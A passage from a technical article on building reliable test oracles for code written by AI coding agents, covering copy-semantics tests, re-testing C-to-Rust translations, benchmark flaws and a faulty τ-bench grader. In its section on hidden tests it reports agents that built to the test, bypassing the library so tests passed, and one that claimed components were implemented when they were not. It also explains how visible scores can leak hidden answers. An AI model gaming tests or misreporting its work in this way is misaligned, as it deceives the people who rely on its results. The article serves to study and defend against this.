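| 4 | new, vip | new, vip | new |

Differential testing finds nothing here, because the two faulty stores agree. Both differ from the snapshot, so the oracle rejects both.

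With random records, the no-copy store fails every time at the first assertion. The shallow store passes a call to `check` only if the record has nothing nested, or if all four changes made after a `put` or `get` are to the outer dictionary. With this generator, that happens less than one time in five, so 100 seeds would almost certainly catch the fault. The oracle also rejects stores that copy in only one of the two methods. `TagsOnlyStore` fails as well, because these records have no `tags` field, so it treats them exactly as the shallow store does.

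Tests rarely need many inputs. Canedo cites a study of 40 Python projects in which property-based tests found 96 per cent of the deliberate faults they detected within 350 inputs.

The generator never puts the same dictionary in two places within a record, because the contract doesn't specify whether a copy should preserve that sharing. The oracle therefore accepts both the deep-copy store and the one that saves records as text. The oracle still depends on the tester's reading of the contract. A tester who thought `get` should return the live record would have written a different final assertion.

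Secrecy matters less for this oracle than for the four probes. A builder who can read the oracle still can't predict the records they will have to handle, and the simplest way to handle them is to copy them properly.

### Re-testing translated programs

The original program can serve as an oracle for its translation, because the two should behave the same way. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Such systems typically run an automatic check, have the model repair whatever fails, and report the share of translations that pass. Only one of the 34 had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. Of the 25 systems whose repair loops ran test inputs, six reported results on inputs that the loop had not used.

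Eleven systems had released both the C and the Rust in a form that others could run. Hassnain ran the programs on newly generated inputs, compared every output, and counted a difference only where the C's behaviour was well defined. (Where it is undefined, the C standard allows any result, so the Rust can't be wrong.)

All eleven systems had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those, the released check had never compared the programs on an input that exposed the defect. For three others, it had run such an input but compared only part of the output.

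One C function calculates n(2n − 1), but its translation calculates n². They agree when n is 0 or 1 and differ for every larger number, giving 15 and 9 when n is 3. The translation system recorded the function as passing both a fuzzer, which tries many inputs, and a model checker, but the model checker's test could never reach the line that compared the two results.

In another case, a translated function that should append a given number of characters always appended the whole string. The translation system had run 14 tests of its own instead of the project's, and none called this function. The project's test for it fails on the translation.

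A Rust translation of the Unix program `tail` had almost the reverse of an aliasing defect. It saved a setting in a new local variable instead of updating the variable that the rest of the program reads. As a result, a request for the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

These results are stronger evidence for fresh inputs than for a new source of expected answers, because many of the systems already used the C program as their oracle. ACTOR, one of the eleven, was evaluated on hidden tests and still counted 26 defective translations as correct. When Hassnain ran the comparison on ACTOR's recorded inputs, it found defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. The hidden tests did not include the inputs that would have exposed the defects in those 26.

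Hassnain also planted small bugs in working translations to measure how many the new test harnesses would catch. The share caught ranged from 20 per cent for a system called C2SaferRust to 91 per cent for PtrTrans. In the C2SaferRust programs, about two-thirds of the missed bugs were in code that the inputs never executed. The released translations therefore probably contain more than 160 defects. The count is also uncertain because a language model grouped the differences into defects, and a person who checked 12 cases disagreed with it about whether two of them should count.

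Using the original program as the oracle also makes its bugs part of the required behaviour. One translation gave the right answer where the C program was wrong, and Hassnain had to count that as a defect. If a C record store mistakenly shared nested data with its callers, a faithful translation would do the same and pass.

### Properties taken from documentation

Most new programs have no original to compare with, but a tester can usually turn rules in their documentation into property-based tests like the record-store oracle. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that reads a Python package, proposes properties and writes tests for them.

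One bug the agent found was in a hashing function that mistakenly used the return value of Python's `.sort()`. This method sorts the list in place and returns `None`, so every list received the same hash. The agent found the bug by testing the simple property that different inputs should have different hashes.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran the same agent on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They reported 180 bugs, most of them found with Claude Opus 5, to the programs' maintainers. Of these, 156 were wrong results, which a tester can detect only with an oracle, and 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the reports and rejected three by the time of the study. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left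 65 new ones.

The high share of wrong results partly reflects the method, since the tests checked for broken rules. A tool designed to crash compilers found 23 crashes in two of the same programs, where the agent had found four, and none of the 23 matched any of those four. But a search for crashes alone would usually miss a shallow copy.

One test involved cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules in the manual and compared its output with cronie's. For a job that should run on Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, cronie also listed midnight on a Monday. The model could expose this because it was based on the manual and not on cronie's code.

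The agent drew the property mainly from documentation in 78 per cent of its tests, and from code, a less independent source, in 14 per cent. It also raised many false alarms. In a sample of 30 different test failures from the ten programs, Naziri and colleagues judged nine to be real faults. In one case that Maaz and colleagues describe, the agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but a date library returned other weekdays for some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of a difference between calendars.

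Both studies looked for faults in existing open-source software, so they don't show how well a model would find properties that its own new code breaks.

### Hidden tests with visible results

A builder can learn a lot from a test suite without reading the tests' code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table component from the React web framework as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. The original source code served as the specification, and 222 behavioural tests compared the new version with it.

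There were 18 runs, three for each agent under each of three conditions. In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests as often as they liked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The instructions for one of these two conditions warned that the tests were a development aid and not the goal, and the instructions for the other omitted that warning.

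The tests could operate the library only through a demo application that the agents were supposed to build on it. Ma and colleagues therefore also checked whether the demo used the library's version of each of four functions, such as sorting and selecting rows, or contained its own.

| Condition | Claude's scores out of 222 | GPT's scores out of 222 | Claude runs that bypassed the library | GPT runs that bypassed the library |
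|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to tests | 165–189 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Test results, with warning | 222 | 161–222 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Test results, no warning | 222 | 221–222 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The 11 runs that used them all scored 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, the demo handled at least one of the four functions itself, and the library's version was unused or missing.

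Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the libraries' column-resizing code in two projects that had both scored 222. Of the 29 resizing tests, 12 then failed in Claude's project, but all 29 still passed in GPT's because its demo had its own resizing code. Another GPT run delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, although its final message described the components as implemented.

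The feedback improved the behaviour that the tests measured. Without it, each program failed 33 to 74 of the tests. But in the runs with feedback, a nearly perfect score was no longer evidence that the library worked.

Something similar could happen with the record store if the tests reach it only through a demo application. A builder could call `deepcopy` in the demo and leave the store making shallow copies. Every test would pass, but the next developer to use the store would get the defect.

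Even with the source hidden, the test names revealed some of the requirements. One included the required height of a table cell, 34 pixels, and others described exactly when a checkbox should appear. The agents could have found these facts in the original program, but the names also showed which facts would be tested. One GPT run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In each run with access to the tests, Claude ran them between 35 and 114 times.

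The experiment covers one task, with only three runs per combination. The agents with test access also received a working demo of the original component, so the test results may not explain the whole difference.

Repeated results can also reveal expected answers directly. Suppose a hidden suite has ten tests, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the builder wants to discover all ten answers.

| What the builder sees after each attempt | Attempts needed |
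|---|---|
| Pass or fail for each test | 1 |
| Number of tests passed | At most 11 |
| Whether all ten passed | Up to 1,024 |

If the builder sees a result for each test, it can answer "yes" to everything and read the correct answers from the passes and failures. If it sees only a total score, it can change one answer at a time and check whether the score rises or falls. If it sees only a single overall verdict, it may have to try every combination. Ma and colleagues don't report agents deliberately extracting answers this way, but an agent that repairs one failure after another gets some of the same information.

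### A development suite and a final suite

Visible tests are still useful to a builder. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handled a series of requests on the same project. Showing them the tests for earlier requests raised the scores of two models by 4 to 5 percentage points. The tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that later work relied on. A tester can keep these benefits by giving the builder one suite for development and withholding another for the final decision.

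1. **Write down the rules.** Somebody other than the builder should list what the contract requires and settle any ambiguity. The builder should receive the rules, along with the names and interfaces that the tests will use, so that it doesn't fail for choosing a different method name.

2. **Divide the tests.** *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) shows the builder the main test for each decision the program must make and hides variations, such as boundary values and different wordings. Between 30 and 60 per cent of the tests stay hidden. For the record store, the four probes could form the development suite. The random oracle could be the final suite, with seeds, field names and nesting depths that the builder hasn't seen.

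3. **Try the final suite on known programs.** It should accept the deep-copy store and reject the no-copy store, the shallow store and the two that copy in only one method. This also confirms that the tests reach their assertions, which the model checker in Hassnain's example did not.

4. **Keep the answers out of reach.** The final suite belongs on a machine that the builder can't access. Error messages and public repositories can leak answers too. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had to stop printing the expected answers in its failure reports, and METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub.

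5. **Test the delivered program once.** The builder should finish before the tester runs the final suite. The tester should call the store directly, with calling code that the builder did not write, and return a single verdict. The version that passes should be the version that people use. One of the C-to-Rust systems released 20 files as successes although its own check had rejected them.

6. **Replace tests after a failure.** The tester can tell the builder which rule the program broke, then move the failed test to the development suite. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* does this for agents in production. The tester then needs new hidden tests for the same rule, because the builder may repair only the example it has seen. In eight of ten runs by one DeepSeek model in *AgentSWE*, the development feedback named a broken requirement, and the finished agent still broke it on held-out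 cases.

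## How can the oracle itself be wrong?

An independent, withheld oracle can still contain mistakes. It may omit the calls that would reveal a defect, require a behavior that the specification leaves open, expect the wrong answer, or change the data it is meant to check. Depending on the mistake, it may accept a faulty record store, reject a correct one, or do both.

### A sequence the oracle never runs

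The random record-store oracle builds each field with `make_value(rng, 3)`, where 3 limits how deeply the data can nest. Suppose the tester had written 1, so that a field could hold a list of numbers but not a list of lists. Suppose also that the builder copies each record like this in both `put` and `get`:

```python
{field: copy.copy(value) for field, value in record.items()}
```

This line copies the outer dictionary and every list or dictionary directly inside it, but nothing deeper. The oracle would accept the store with every seed because none of its records go deeper. If a customer record held a list of address dictionaries, the store and its caller would still share those dictionaries. With the original limit of 3, a few seeds would usually expose the fault.

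An aliasing fault got past the official tests of DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks with hand-written tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to add stepped slices to an interpreter, so that `a[::-1] = a` would reverse an array. The agent's code copied elements one at a time from the array on the right into the array on the left. In this statement they are the same array, so the code overwrites elements before reading them. Starting from 10, 20, 30, it gives 10, 20, 10 instead of 30, 20, 10. The submission passed because the official tests assigned only separate literals, such as `[50, 30, 10]`.

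Yao and colleagues used language-model agents to search for such gaps. For each submission that had passed a benchmark's tests, an agent looked for requirements the submission might break and wrote new tests for them. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the submission failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task required the tested behaviour.

Of 4,487 passing submissions from five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4 per cent) failed at least one such test. The rate was 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5 per cent on DeepSWE, so writing tests by hand did not prevent the problem. These figures depend on how the agents interpreted each task. A reduced version of the method reused tests from a few submissions on all the others, and only about half of its rejections matched those of the full audit. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear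 task descriptions.

### A choice the specification leaves open

A tester might require, without noticing, that a copy preserve sharing between two fields of a record, which the store's contract leaves open:

```python
def test_shared_address(store):
    address = {"city": "Leeds"}
    store.put("r1", {"home": address, "billing": address})
    returned = store.get("r1")
    assert returned["home"] is returned["billing"]
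```

The deep-copy store passes this test, but so do the no-copy and shallow stores, which are faulty. A store that saves records as JSON text fails it, even though it meets the contract.

A test can also depend on a private detail, such as the name `_data` in the example stores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many such tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects whose hidden tests come from the developers' own fixes. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task.

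They judged that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8 per cent, they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was named in the developers' fix but nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail before its behaviour was tested. Another task described one problem with a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

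The 82 tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. The audit did not cover 362 tasks. o3 solved those more consistently, so their tests are less likely to reject correct work.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

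| Reviewers of the 286 flagged tasks | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating agents, with a researcher's final judgement | 200 | 27.4% |
| Software engineers, five per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The findings of both audits are OpenAI's own, and they concern benchmarks on which it reports its models' scores.

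Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate that OpenAI gives for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks, but the agent-assisted review left only 531 tasks that it did not consider broken. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the review considered broken. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers judged the main problem to be tests that check too little.

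A model can also pass an overspecified test by remembering the original fix. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned this parameter and the version of the Django web framework that introduced it.

Checking a test against a reference solution does not reveal whether the test is overspecified, because the reference makes only one of the choices the description allows. In a DeepSWE task, agents had to add a flag called `is_following_end` to a widget that displays a log. The description did not say whether the flag should be true when automatic scrolling was off. The reference solution made it false, but all 30 submissions that Yao and colleagues examined made it true. A test they had generated passed on the reference and failed on all 30 submissions, so they blamed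 the description and did not count the failures against the submissions.

### An expected answer that is wrong

Testers often keep a simple model of what a program should contain and compare the two after each operation. Here is a careless version for the record store:

```python
class CarelessOracle:
    def __init__(self, store):
        self.store = store
        self.expected = {}

    def put(self, key, record):
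        self.store.put(key, record)
        self.expected[key] = record        # an alias, not a snapshot

    def check(self, key):
        assert self.store.get(key) == self.expected[key]
```

The oracle's own dictionary is a no-copy store, so it has the same fault as a test that begins with `expected = record`. Storing `dict(record)` instead would make it a shallow store. The table shows which stores each version of the oracle accepts when the test makes one change between `put` and `check`.

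| Change | Accepted when the oracle keeps an alias | Accepted when the oracle keeps a shallow copy |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's `name` field | No copy | Shallow, deep |
| Caller's nested list | No copy, shallow | No copy, shallow |
| Nested list returned by `get` | All three | All three |

Each version accepts the store that makes the same copying mistake as the oracle, whatever the change. This can happen even if the tester read the contract correctly and wrote the oracle without seeing the builder's code, because the tester can still make a coding error in the oracle.

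### Expected answers by agreement

An oracle can also take its answers from existing programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for programming-contest problems. Each agent saw the problem and one accepted human solution, but not the official tests or the programs that its tests would judge. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote tests for 41 problems from the contest site Codeforces, all published after the model's declared training cutoff. Several language models made 1,964 attempts at the problems, and 596 of the resulting programs compiled and passed the public sample tests.

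To decide which of the 596 programs were wrong, the researchers ran three human solutions that Codeforces had accepted. They used the output as the expected answer if at least two solutions ran successfully and all the successful ones agreed. A program counted as buggy if it crashed or gave a different output on a valid input from any of the six test sources in the comparison. This procedure found 63 buggy programs. None of these tests exposed a bug in the other 533, but those programs could still be wrong.

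With 50 inputs per problem, the agent's tests exposed about 60 of the 63 buggy programs, a coverage of 0.952. The strongest baseline, a published test-generation method called CodeContests+, exposed about 51, a coverage of 0.809. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in coverage runs from 0.028 to 0.331, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. The 63 also exclude any bug that every method missed, so both scores measure coverage only of bugs that at least one method found.

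The three human solutions could share an error, and their agreement would then make a wrong answer look certain. Xie and colleagues looked for such errors by letting model-written programs vote on the answers to 1,795 of the agent's inputs. In 15 cases, the programs' most common output differed from the expected one. The researchers concluded that the human solutions were right in all 15, so the vote would have chosen a wrong answer shared by several programs over the correct one. They confirmed 13 by brute force, checking every possibility, and judged the other two by less direct reasoning. The vote cannot find a mistake that both groups make, because it flags only cases where the models disagree with the human solutions.

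Another experiment in the same work shows that a human consensus can be wrong. It used eight accepted solutions per problem as the oracle to test programs that a different contest site, AtCoder, had already accepted. On one problem, the oracle marked 123 programs as buggy. When the researchers compared the answers with those of 200 accepted programs, the eight-solution oracle was the outlier, and they withdrew all 123 findings. On another problem, a solver written separately to check the findings relied on the same misreading of the problem statement as the buggy programs. A brute-force calculation exposed the mistake.

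A site's acceptance doesn't guarantee that a program is correct either. Of the 20,375 accepted programs in the AtCoder sample, one agent's tests exposed 589 as faulty, and five agents' tests together exposed 906. The researchers had discarded a further 1,094 programs because every input that made them fail broke the problem's stated rules. They removed another 24 over rounding differences, a difficulty that also arises in the launch program's specification.

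Yao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the filter they used. The filter keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes, so it discards a valid test whenever the reference breaks the requirement being tested. If the reference were the shallow store, the filter would discard probes 3 and 4.

### A grader that changed what it was judging

Suppose an agent has to save a corrected customer record in a deep-copy store. A grader works out the right answer by saving the reference record in the same store:

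```python
def grade(store, reference_record):
    actual = snapshot(store.get("r1"))
    store.put("r1", reference_record)      # replay the reference solution
    expected = snapshot(store.get("r1"))
    return actual == expected
```

If the agent saved the wrong record, the first call correctly returns `False`. But the store now holds the reference record, so a second call compares that record with itself and returns `True`. Replaying the solution in a new store would avoid the problem.

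Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this fault in τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers and update a database. The grader worked in this order:

1. It computed a hash, a short code that identifies the contents of the database, from the state that the agent had left.
2. It reset the database and carried out the reference solution's actions in it.
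3. It computed a second hash and compared the two.
4. It returned the verdict without restoring the agent's data.

The verdict was correct, and the benchmark's own scores were unaffected because its software did not read the database again. Chen's separate scoring program read the database again after each session ended and found the reference solution's changes instead of the agent's, so even an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

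Chen could not rerun the 4,320 episodes under the same conditions, but the records included every action the agents had taken. Repeating those actions on a clean database reduced the number of episodes that passed the database check from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent.

The error also distorted the comparison between agents because it inflated their scores by different amounts, from 24 to 34 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score before the correction, though its lead was too small to be meaningful. Afterwards it was third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus.

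Two simple checks would have caught the fault. A repeat-scoring check grades the same finished episode twice and requires the same verdict. A terminal-state check confirms that the database still holds the agent's data after the session has ended. Both checks work only on an episode where the agent's data differ from the reference solution's, because otherwise the overwriting has no visible effect.

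Chen tested a set of eight checks by putting faults into the graders for τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and for an artificial task. The faults fell into seven classes:

- never restoring the data
- restoring the data only if the grading succeeds
- restoring the data but not the record of the agent's actions
- giving verdicts that depend on the order of grading
- passing everything
- ignoring the database
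- rejecting harmless variations in the wording of an answer

The 21 faults in these classes gave 63 combinations with the three graders. Chen could show that the fault changed the grader's behaviour in 57 of them, and the checks caught 54 of those. The checks raised no false alarm on the repaired grader. Because Chen wrote the faults, 54 out of 57 does not estimate what share of unknown faults the checks would find.

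All three misses were the same fault, in which the grader suppressed an error that occurred during grading. One check was supposed to cause such an error and confirm that the grader reported it and restored the data. Because no error reached the check, it recorded the case as "not applicable" instead of a failure.

A Python tester can easily make a similar mistake. A failed `assert` raises an `AssertionError`, which `except Exception` catches. If a test runner uses it to ignore crashes, it will ignore failed assertions too, and every store will pass.

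The checks did not transfer to a second benchmark, because Chen couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from its records.

### Testing the oracle

If a tester runs the oracle on programs whose correct verdicts are known, a wrong verdict often shows which mistake the oracle contains. For this test, the earlier set of record stores also needs the JSON-text store and the store that copies only two levels.

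| Program | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-copy store | Accept | The expected value changes with the caller's record |
| JSON-text store | Accept | A test depends on private names or on shared inner objects |
| No-copy store | Reject | The expected value is an alias, or nothing changes after `put` |
| Shallow store | Reject | No test changes a nested object |
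| Deep copy in `put` only | Reject | No test edits a returned record |
| Deep copy in `get` only | Reject | No test edits the caller's record after `put` |
| Copies two levels only | Reject | The test records have too little nesting |

The tester should also read the failure messages, because a store that lacks an expected method name will fail regardless of how it handles copying. The planted bugs in translated Rust programs showed how much test harnesses can miss. The set should also include a store whose methods do nothing. Yao and colleagues use a similar control, running a benchmark's tests on the unmodified code. A test that passes there can't show whether the agent made the required change.

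To test repeated scoring, the tester should take a program that ought to fail, grade its output twice, compare the verdicts, and check that neither grading changed the stored data. Running the tests in a different order can expose other kinds of leftover state.

The oracle will still sometimes disagree with a program that looks reasonable, and a person should settle these cases by reading the specification. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI asked its engineers to form a view from the task description, tests and reference solution before reading the automatic analysis, and sent disputed cases for further review.

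A majority vote among models is a poor way to decide whether the task description or the programs are at fault. Yao and colleagues use a rule that depends partly on such a vote. If a task only implies a requirement and most models ignore it, they attribute the failure to the task description rather than the programs. But they warn that models may all have misread a clear requirement in the same way.

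Suppose most models write the shallow store, and the agent applying the rule decides that "independent copy" only implies a requirement about nested lists. The agent would then excuse the defect because it is common. A person can decide that "independent" covers the nested lists and uphold the failures. If the wording is ambiguous, it is fair to add the missing sentence to the contract and let the builder try again.
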